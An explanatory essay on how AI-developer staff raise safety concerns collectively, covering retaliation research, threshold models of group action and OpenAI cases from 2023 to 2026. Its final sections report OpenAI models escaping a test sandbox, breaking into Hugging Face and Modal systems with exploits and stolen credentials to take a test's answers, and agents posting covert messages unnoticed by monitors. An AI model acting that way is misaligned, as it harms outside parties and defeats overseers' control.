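# Collective channels for staff to raise safety concerns inside AI developers

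## Why objecting alone is risky and how acting together might help

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to test each model before release, and those people often learn of its faults before anyone outside does. Some come to believe that their employer is taking a risk it should not take. They can say so alone or through a collective channel, meaning any route by which several workers, or someone acting for them, raise a concern with people who can act on it. The main kinds are open letters, trade unions, safety committees, ombudspersons and systems that match confidential reports. Airlines, nuclear sites, oil platforms and hospitals have run versions of these for years, but they are mostly new at AI developers. Much of their appeal is the hope that they protect workers from retaliation, which is harm an employer does to a worker for raising a concern, such as dismissal,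 demotion, lost equity or exclusion from work.

An employee who has seen the test results for a new model and thinks it is unsafe to release can keep quiet, object inside the company (to her manager or whoever decides on releases), go outside it (to a regulator, legislator or journalist), or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for such choices in a 1970 book. *Exit* is leaving an organisation that has got worse, *voice* is trying to change it, and *loyalty* is the attachment that makes members slower to leave and, unless it is blind, more willing to speak up. Voice can be directed at insiders or outsiders, and so can whistleblowing, which is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act.

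Some years after *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had assumed exit generally involves no sacrifice unless people feel loyalty, while voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. Leaving an AI developer usually means giving up money too, because part of an employee's pay is in shares she does not yet own. Her departure may also affect her colleagues. The people who mind most about a decline tend to leave first, and a safety team that has lost its most worried members will object less, whatever the state of the model. Hirschman also came to think that he had underrated voice, partly because some people find the effort of speaking up worthwhile in itself. Group letters usually need someone like that to sign first.

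### What exposes a lone objector

Most of the best-known AI developers are based in the United States, where employment is at will by default. An employer can dismiss a worker for any reason or none, unless a law or contract prohibits that reason. A worker who suspects retaliation therefore has to show why the company acted, and the company holds most of the evidence.

Employees who object may also put their shares at risk. Shares typically vest, that is, become the employee's own, over several years, and someone who loses the job before then loses the unvested part. Even vested shares have not always been secure. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, one OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a worker or former worker to criticise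 the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists colleagues' shares among the causes of self-censorship, because when everybody gains from a launch or a rise in the company's value, a person who wants to delay the launch is asking the whole team to give something up. Confidentiality agreements can also make employees worry about breach of contract, and the same paper notes that this worry can extend to conversations with external reviewers.

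Anonymity offers limited protection when few people have seen the evidence. If six people have seen a test result, an anonymous complaint about it has six possible authors, and the manager probably remembers which of them argued about it in a meeting. The AI industry is also small. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, describe it as relatively tight-knit and therefore expect reporting to have serious social consequences. A prospective employer could easily hear that an applicant is considered difficult before meeting them.

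A model may be dangerous even if no one has broken a law, which can leave an objector without legal protection. Sayidali and colleagues point out that US law mostly protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI safety fall outside those categories.

Finally, the company may dismiss her and give some other reason. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues remark that almost no one could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reported a similar dispute that October, in which three fired OpenAI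 workers said publicly that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company cited mishandling of sensitive information.

When an employee is dismissed after raising a concern, the employer's and the employee's accounts of why can both be accurate. In a company with strict rules on information, many employees will have broken one at some point. If the employer overlooks a breach by a quiet employee but dismisses a troublesome one for the same thing, the breach is a real reason and the dismissal is still retaliation. Workers who expect to be dismissed for poor work also sometimes raise a concern to make the dismissal look bad. A court would need to know how the company treated comparable employees who had said nothing, and someone who objected alone rarely has those records.

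### How often employers punish people who report

No one has measured a rate of retaliation for AI developers. Three studies of other workplaces give some idea of the range.

The best documented survey is the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). The board, a federal agency that hears civil servants' appeals, sent a survey to 71,970 federal employees in 2010, and 58 percent responded. About 11 percent had seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year, and roughly two-thirds of those had reported it. Of those who reported, 42.5 percent said that others had identified them as the source. In that group, 44 percent said nothing had happened to them, 13.3 percent said they had been threatened with reprisal, and 21.6 percent said they had suffered reprisal. The board also asked whether respondents had experienced "some type of reprisal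 or threat of reprisal", and 36.2 percent said yes. That is more than the 34.9 percent the two earlier answers would total even if nobody gave both.

The rate is much lower if the reporters whose identity stayed hidden suffered nothing. In that case, 36.2 percent of identified reporters comes to about 15 percent of everyone who reported. Both figures are fair descriptions, and the gap between them is a first hint of how much hiding a reporter's identity could help.

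Business employees report higher rates of retaliation. *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), run by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US non-profit, collected answers from 75,495 employees in 42 countries through an online panel. It asked about 26 types of misconduct and counted anyone who perceived retaliation after some or all of their reports. The median country's rate was 46 percent, with Brazil lowest at 30 percent and India highest at 74 percent. According to ECI's fuller account, the form of retaliation employees most often perceived was exclusion. ECI's earlier research also found that most retaliation comes within three weeks of the report. A dismissed objector might therefore naturally point to timing as evidence of retaliation, but this evidence is weak if the person objects every month.

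Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with dates from 1978 to 2020, and spent an hour and a half to three hours on each. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases, a range that reflects missing information in some of them. The whistleblower was unjustly dismissed in 20 to 30 percent of cases, and reporting harmed their career in 43 to 57 percent. As Beri and Baker stress, these are famous people whose disclosures succeeded. An employee whose manager quietly thanked them for raising a concern would be unlikely to appear on such a list.

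So the rate ranges from about 15 to 67 percent, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count. The definition alone can double it. For example, in Australian public-sector research described by IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the state of Victoria, people who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues treated them badly in 41 percent of cases, and that they suffered some negative repercussion in 81 percent.

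Self-reports can also overstate or understate how often retaliation happens. A worker who misses a promotion after complaining may blame the complaint when the manager had another reason and explained it poorly, which inflates the rate. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board raises this possibility about its own figures. Surveys can also miss the people who fared worst, which lowers the rate. Among the roughly 400 federal employees who perceived a reprisal or threat, 8.9 percent said their agency had fired them. The board found this odd, because a survey of current staff excludes fired employees unless the agency reinstates or rehires them. ECI likewise surveyed only people in work, so it missed anyone who had lost a job for reporting and had not found another.

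Changes of method also make trends hard to trust. *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), a brief from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, quotes ECI's original US figure for 2020 as 79 percent. ECI's later report gives 71 percent for the US in 2020 and 53 percent in 2022. ECI (2025) found 49 percent among some 2,800 employees of for-profit US companies in 2023. Employers may have improved that quickly, but the two figures for 2020 differ by eight points, so part of the fall may well come from changes in measurement.

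None of these figures separates people who reported alone from people who reported with others, which would be the most useful comparison. They do provide some evidence that retaliation is common enough that a sensible employee will take it into account, and that dismissal is much rarer than coldness, poor appraisals and exclusion. Fear is only one reason people stay quiet. When the Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees what would matter in deciding whether to report, 97 percent named danger to people's lives, and whether the agency would act on the report mattered more than any fear of unpleasant consequences. Staff would probably stop using a channel that protected them but never led to action.

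### Five collective forms

The simplest way to act together is a letter or petition, which workers sign and send to management or the board, or publish. They need nobody's permission and can produce one within days, but it usually shows the employer who signed.

A union is an organisation of workers that bargains on their behalf. To have its full powers, it normally needs union recognition, which means the employer accepts, voluntarily or under an order, that the union bargains for a defined group of its workers. Safety representatives are workers with legal rights to inspect, investigate and be consulted on workplace safety. In some countries unions can appoint them, and elsewhere their colleagues elect them.

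A safety committee is a standing body that reviews risks. Management or the board may appoint its members, staff may elect them, or the two sides may share the seats, and the choice makes a large difference. An ombudsperson is a neutral official who hears concerns confidentially, outside the management line, and helps resolve them. This channel is only weakly collective, because each worker comes alone. But an ombudsperson who has heard the same worry from seven people can report the pattern to the chief executive without naming anyone.

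Matched reports are the least familiar. The system that handles them is usually called an information escrow. It holds a confidential report and releases it only when a set condition is met, usually a matching report from someone else. Until then, the employer does not learn that anyone has complained.

### How numbers could protect

The simplest argument for acting together is that a large group is harder to replace. A developer can replace one safety researcher in a few months, but if it dismisses forty who signed a joint letter, it may lose the ability to run its own tests, and competitors will be glad to hire them. This argument assumes, however, that the employer must punish everyone or no one. It can instead punish only the two signers who organised the letter, which leaves them unprotected and warns the other thirty-eight.

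A concern is also more credible when several people raise it. A manager can attribute one engineer's alarm to temperament or a grudge, but has more trouble doing so when five people describe the same failed test. How much the extra names add depends on whether each person looked at the test themselves. If four of them signed a letter because they trust the fifth, the letter still rests on one observation. For this reason, an escrow that matches separately written reports adds more credibility than a petition, where everyone has read the same draft.

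When many people sign a statement, the employer also has no obvious target, because no one person is the author. But the employer might still be able to trace the first draft to whoever wrote it, quite possibly on a company laptop.

US labour law protects "concerted activity", which means workers acting together, or for one another, over their working conditions. This protection does not cover a person pursuing a purely private complaint, so an employee who objects alone can gain it when a colleague joins them.

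Finally, a committee or union outlasts its individual members. It keeps meeting, and its minutes record what the company promised. A petition ends once management answers or ignores it, and the people who cared may have left by the next launch. Unlike a one-off letter, though, a committee or union can become less effective over time or come to depend on the management that pays for it.

### Why a willing group may still stay silent

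These advantages begin only once a group exists, and each person would prefer to join after the others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

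In a hypothetical team of ten, everyone thinks a launch should wait, and the whole team can see who has signed a letter saying so. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of signatures they need to see before adding their own. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 signs without waiting for anyone. That signature is enough for the person with threshold 1, two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

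If the colleague who wanted to see one name takes on a mortgage and now wants to see two, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The first person signs, but nobody else is willing to sign a letter with only one name on it. Management sees a lone complainer, even though the average threshold has only moved from 4.5 to 4.6 and no one's opinion of the launch has changed.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for everyone to join. For every number L from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower. With L equal to 1, the original team passes because two people have thresholds of 1 or lower. The altered team has only one such person and gets stuck at one signature. Even a very willing group can fail the test. If each of the ten would sign after just one colleague,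 but none will go first, nobody signs. A short list of signatures, or none, is therefore not reliable evidence that the rest of the staff are content.

In the altered team, all ten would be willing to sign if they did so at the same moment, because each would have nine companions. They only need a way to do this without anyone having to sign alone first. Each could privately tell the same trusted person how many others must sign, and that person could publish all ten names together once everyone's condition was met. Matched reports use this idea, as does the common practice of collecting signatures privately and publishing them only after reaching an agreed number.

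Real people are less exact about their thresholds than this. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed rule with a probability of acting, 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is now a person's threshold and L the share of the group already acting, both in percent, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. At one of the values they used, m = 0.2, a member of the altered team who wants to see 20 percent sign and sees only 10 percent has a 12 percent chance of signing anyway in any round. If the first signer doesn't withdraw, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one of the two colleagues with this threshold signs within three rounds, which could lead others to sign. In the simulations, a little randomness made outcomes less dependent on one gap in the sequence, and the effect grew with the size of the group. A missing second signer should thus matter more in a team of ten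 than in a company of thousands. However, signing a letter against an employer's plans is probably more deliberate than the random choices in these simulations, and a company that punishes the first signer raises everyone else's threshold at once.

### Judging whether a channel worked

Channels as different as a petition at a software company and a reporting scheme for pilots can be compared by asking what happened to those who spoke, whether the concern reached someone able to act on it, whether anything changed, and how well the channel separated sound concerns from unsound ones.

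Whether objectors keep their jobs doesn't show whether the company acted on their concern. Signers may keep their jobs because nobody with authority read the letter, and a company may drop a risky plan but still dismiss the person who objected to it. It is also hard to tell whether an objection caused a change, since a firm that delays a launch after a petition may have had other reasons to delay and will seldom say that staff pressure was the reason.

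Sorting gets the least attention of the four, though managers have good reason to care about it. Employees can misjudge risk, both individually and as a group. A channel that passes on every concern will overwhelm the people who receive the reports. Beri and Baker note, for example, that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Many of the unrewarded tips may still have been accurate. Requiring strong proof or a second witness, however, will hold back some true warnings. Later events don't always settle who was right, either. If a company releases a model over staff objections and no disaster follows, the risk may have been small, or it may have been large and the company lucky.

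Lone objectors can be punished more often than people who sign group letters even if acting together offers no protection, because of selection. Whether people sign depends partly on how dangerous they think it is, so big letters tend to appear at companies, and at moments, where signing was already fairly safe. Suppose a tolerant employer punishes 10 percent of objectors and a hostile employer punishes 60 percent, whether they object alone or together. If equal numbers of people object alone at each company, 35 percent of lone objectors are punished. If group letters form only at the tolerant company, 10 percent of signers are punished. Comparing the two rates would suggest that acting together cuts the risk by more than two-thirds, although in this example it has no effect.

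The bias can also make collective action look more dangerous than it is, because workers may band together only once a conflict has turned bitter. Letters that never gained a second signature leave hardly any record, whichever way the bias runs. The fact that a group of signatories went unpunished is therefore weak evidence that their numbers protected them. The evidence would be stronger if the same employer had punished a lone objector over a similar concern shortly before, or if a law or regulator had required tolerant and hostile employers alike to provide the channel.

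## OpenAI in 2023 and 2024: two staff letters and the exit agreements

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, comes close to allowing that comparison. Between November 2023 and June 2024, its staff signed two open letters, and the company dismissed a researcher who had taken a security concern to the board largely by himself. Almost all staff signed the letter defending the chief executive, but only four current OpenAI employees signed the one about safety, all anonymously.

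### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the for-profit company that sold its products. The directors' duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. On Friday 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. One director, Natasha McCauley, explained the decision more fully in testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, describing lies, resistance to oversight and concerns from senior leaders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also said the directors had heard that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

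By Monday, staff had written a letter telling the directors that they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, according to Silicon Republic (2023), and calling on them to resign. The signers threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. About 500 people, including several executives, signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. The other directors held out at first, but Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats, as Senator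 Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) later noted in a letter to him.

It remains the strongest show of staff power at an AI developer, but the signers had unusual advantages. Employees normally give something up when they leave, but these employees could name a rich company that they might all join together. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, as Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*. The directors therefore faced pressure from investors and staff at the same time, and it is hard to say whether either group would have succeeded alone.

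The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so employees cash out their equity in tender offers, which are sales the company arranges with investors. One ran from November 2023 to March 2024, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2024). Investors would have had little reason to buy into a company that had just lost its chief executive and most of its staff. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) argues that most employees preferred a conventional start-up whose commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions. This is plausible, but nobody has established how many signers were thinking about the sale.

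Some employees may have signed the letter under pressure. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who didn't sign, has spoken of such pressure. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent replacement. Helen Toner, another of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that employees had heard of only two possible outcomes, his return or the company's destruction. Techyes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired* also reports her claim that many people feared opposing Altman because they had seen him retaliate against others. Toner was a party to the dispute and was describing other people's motives.

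The running count probably added to the pressure to sign. While the letter was still gathering names, the journalist Kara Swisher posted that 505 employees had signed, which was probably more than almost anyone needed to see before signing. A letter with 747 names also exposed the 23 employees who had not signed. thezvi observes that a large share of the non-signers had left within about six months. They may have left because they disliked the company's direction, because colleagues excluded them, or both.

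The letter was not a safety complaint, because it asked the directors to resign rather than to use their authority to restrain the company. The signers did appeal to OpenAI's mission, writing that the dismissal had undermined it, and the company's collapse could well have dispersed its safety researchers. But the directors had published only one general reason for the dismissal, so most employees had little basis for judging it.

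Whether the signers were right is still in dispute. Woo and Palazzolo reported that an investigation led by the board, most of whose members were by then new, exonerated Altman before he resumed his seat in March 2024. McCauley was as critical as ever when she testified two years later. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI during these events, told the same court she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The staff's threat would have worked equally well whether the old board was right, and they were removing the main check on the company, or wrong, and they were correcting a serious mistake.

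### The exit agreements

Few former employees joined public argument about OpenAI's leadership. In May 2024 it became clear that many former employees had signed agreements not to criticise the company.

The paperwork OpenAI gave new employees promised them equity. It also said the company could cancel their vested units if they didn't sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims against an employer, so few people gave the requirement much thought.

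The document she received on leaving went much further. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on 17 May 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Because people who signed couldn't mention the agreement, each departing employee had to decide whether to sign without knowing if anyone before them had objected.

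Piper's second report described what happened to people who hesitated to sign. In two cases the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer, according to the extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. When one former employee declined to sign and took legal advice, the company stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. A former employee shut out of tender offers may hold equity worth millions of dollars and have no way to turn it into cash.

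Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who risked his equity by refusing these terms, joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety", according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. By his account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and would not sign the exit paperwork. He was prepared to forfeit all his vested equity, which he put at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth.

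OpenAI backed down within a week of the first Vox story. Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo pointed out that his signature was reportedly on some of the documents that contained it. Executives can sign documents without reading every clause, so the signature doesn't establish whether he knew, but the company was responsible for the terms either way.

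Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes a staff meeting on 22 May at which Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract. The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses and said it would remove the wording from future exit contracts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for agreements in which the company and the employee had each promised not to disparage the other.

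These promises did not change the rules on selling equity. Former staff still had lower limits than current staff in some tender offers, and those who had joined competitors could be excluded. OpenAI changed this in late June, according to another CNBC report on Newsio (2024). Former employees would sell on the same terms as current employees, except that current employees would have priority if staff wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. The looser rules applied to the sale to SoftBank that Fortune (2024) reported that December.

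One man's refusal to sign and the documents a reporter obtained did much to bring about the change to the exit agreements, but current employees had also been complaining. Each of them would face the same paperwork when they left, so they were concerned about their own money as well as free speech. That gave OpenAI a reason to act quickly, which it would not have had if one team had been worried about one model.

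### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner had tried the more conventional route of writing a memo. He worked on the "superalignment" team, which studied how to keep very capable AI systems under human control, and his memo said that OpenAI's protection against foreign theft was badly inadequate. He showed it to a few colleagues and some leaders, most of whom, he says, found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he calls a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members.

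According to his account in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, the board then pressed management about security, management was angry that he had gone to the board, and HR gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him some months later, in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo first reported the dismissal, citing one person with knowledge of it, and attributed it to an alleged leak.

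Aschenbrenner, quoted by NDTV, says the alleged leak was a document on safety and security measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He says the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever a person can, by 2027 or 2028. He maintains that he had removed anything sensitive, that OpenAI had already published a similar timescale, and that employees often sought outside comments this way. He also says the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than just warning him again, because of the security memo.

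If that last claim is accurate, the document prompted OpenAI to punish Aschenbrenner, but the memo made the punishment as severe as dismissal, so it was still retaliation. Aschenbrenner also recalls a company lawyer asking about his team's loyalty and what he did during the November crisis. Those questions have no obvious bearing on a leak, though his is the only public account of the interview.

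His concern reached the board within weeks, and by his account board members at least asked management hard questions. He had raised it alone, and he lost his job within months. Fortune (2025) reports that he then published a long essay on AI that became the basis for a hedge fund, a recovery that most employees considering a memo to the board can't count on.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It argues that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation keep employees quiet.

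Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Four current and two former OpenAI employees withheld their names. Of the seven people who signed by name, six had already left their companies, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. No current OpenAI employee signed openly, whereas 747 had put their names to the letter supporting Altman about six months earlier.

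The signers asked AI companies for four commitments, with mixed results by late 2026.

The letter's signatories wanted companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to stop punishing such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits. OpenAI had conceded most of this twelve days before the letter, and its new rules on share sales dealt with much of the rest. Some doubt remained, and that July five senators asked OpenAI about its treatment of employees who raise concerns, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. They wanted the company to give up any other means of penalising critics, including exclusion from tender offers. OpenAI replied by repeating that it would not cancel vested equity. Its concessions also did not bind other developers, and Google DeepMind has had its own lifelong non-disparagement clause.

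The letter also called for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. OpenAI told the senators that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, three months before the letter, and it now has a written policy on raising concerns. A company hotline partly meets this demand, but it doesn't give employees an independent recipient, and they have to trust the company's word that it cannot identify them. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received and how many had reached the board, which are the right questions to ask of any such channel.

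Progress is harder to judge on the demand for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. By the end of July 2024, OpenAI had prohibited retaliation in its handbook and told staff there that they could report to any government agency. Former employees have since criticised the company freely, and twelve of them asked a court in April 2025 to hear their views in Musk's lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025). Current employees appear to be in a worse position, given the disputed dismissals of 2026.

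The remaining demand, and the boldest, was that companies promise not to retaliate against anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed. The signers accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. But the employee would often be the one deciding that the process had failed, which gives companies an understandable reason to refuse. New laws have mostly protected reports to the authorities instead. California's, for example, covers safety disclosures only where the danger exceeds 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues described the broader federal proposals as still before Congress in August 2026.

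### How much the letter achieved

The hotline opened in March and the company withdrew its threat to vested equity in May, both before the letter, so the letter can't be credited with either change. The withdrawal followed directly from the Vox reports and complaints from current staff.

If the letter had a direct effect, it was most likely the change to share sales. The change came within three weeks of the letter, whose wording on vested benefits plainly covers such sales. But CNBC had reported on the selling rules in detail on 11 June, after the letter and before the change, and former employees were already worried about them. The letter may have helped, but the company might well have changed the rules without it.

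In July, one or more anonymous whistleblowers sent a separate complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investment laws, alleging that OpenAI's contracts illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the government. Their letter to the commission's chair is dated 1 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. According to Warren and Trahan, the terms they objected to included a requirement to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and a waiver of the financial rewards that whistleblowers can receive. Unlike an open letter, which a company can ignore, the complaint alleged breaches of rules that a regulator could enforce. OpenAI sent staff a further notice and updated its documents that same month. Senators were also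 writing to the company, so these changes can't be confidently attributed to the June letter.

The June letter's influence in Congress is easier to see. The Republican senator Charles Grassley cited it in a letter to Altman, along with two Washington Post articles and the SEC complaint (Grassley 2024). He introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May. But he had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade, and the complaint alone would have given him a reason to act. Warren and Trahan seem to have known the letter mainly through the press. They quote it as saying that its signers had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but that line comes from Kokotajlo's resignation email, which the New York Times had quoted in its story about the letter.

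Juliette Powell, a researcher who has studied employee protests for years, told TechRepublic early on that employees' letters don't amount to much without support from the public and the press. The events at OpenAI mostly support her view. The letter helped turn a scandal about one company's contracts into demands that legislators could take up, but the contracts had already changed because of press reports and what current staff stood to lose.

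The letter is also a poor test of how well a collective channel separates sound concerns from unsound ones, because the signers made no claim about any particular model. Platformer complained at the time that they offered few specifics, but acknowledged that their confidentiality agreements might be the reason. The one checkable allegation came from Kokotajlo, who said in the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied it, and Platformer counted the denial against the whistleblowers. According to Warren and Trahan, Microsoft later reversed its denial, so the allegation that had looked weak in June turned out to be sound.

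The June letter doesn't show that signing as a group protects staff, even though OpenAI had dismissed a lone objector that spring and there is no public sign that it punished the signatories. OpenAI could not dismiss the five former employees who signed by name, and before the letter appeared it had promised not to cancel their equity. The four current employees signed anonymously, so if any of them kept their jobs, anonymity may have protected them more than the other twelve signatures did.

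## OpenAI in 2026: the slowdown petition and three dismissals

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition signed by staff at several competing AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. Eventually 394 OpenAI employees signed it, most under their own names. In June 2024, no one then working at OpenAI had openly signed the public letter on the related subject of AI safety. About two months after the petition appeared, OpenAI dismissed three of the employees who had signed it, all of whom worked on safety.

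### What the petition asked for

The signers argue that the leading AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society might need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

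The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Some coverage missed this distinction, including ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

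A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had broken out of a closed test environment. According to Nolan, the models found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. There they took the answers to the cybersecurity test they were being given. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs, and reports Altman's statement that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

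The breach probably led some people to sign, but the idea was already circulating. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June.

### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved a copy of the list from the day it was published. It has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. The total was 1,224 a day later, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Willison later recorded 1,324. The figure of 394 for OpenAI comes from the three employees it dismissed.

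Many signers were senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer also signed. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026).

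Signers could stay anonymous, and 267 of the first 1,134 (24 percent) did. Dozens of these worked at Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was near the top of the list, so fear of their current employer can't fully explain their anonymity. Some may have been worried about a future employer, or may not have wanted strangers to find their names.

The list had more than a thousand names on its first day, so most people who came across it would be joining many others if they signed. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Researchers at rival companies may each have privately wanted a way to slow down without knowing how many others did.

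### How the employers received it

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the staff petition from their official accounts, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

The companies had little reason to object, because the petition was addressed to the government and demanded nothing from employers. An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, even if every company would prefer that they all slow down together. A government-backed system could remove that disadvantage. Huxiu also reports that some academics and people in the industry suspected that leading companies had fallen behind and wanted regulation to change the rules.

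Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did object, arguing in a response published the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger. This put Meta's signers publicly at odds with him, although the company's chief scientist was on their side.

The petition quickly reached people in government. Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, endorsed it on 4 August in a statement titled *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). He cited it as support for "clear, mandatory rules", which go well beyond what the signers had requested. The petition's influence on officials is hard to separate from that of the breach, or from what company leaders were already telling the White House.

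### Two employees who had warned about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees had raised a much more specific concern months before the breach. They told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from New York Times reporting that House Democrats cited in a letter to Altman, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

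Later events supported the two employees. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee telling Time magazine that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Catching a known incident in a replay is easier than catching a new one live, but the result suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to intervene.

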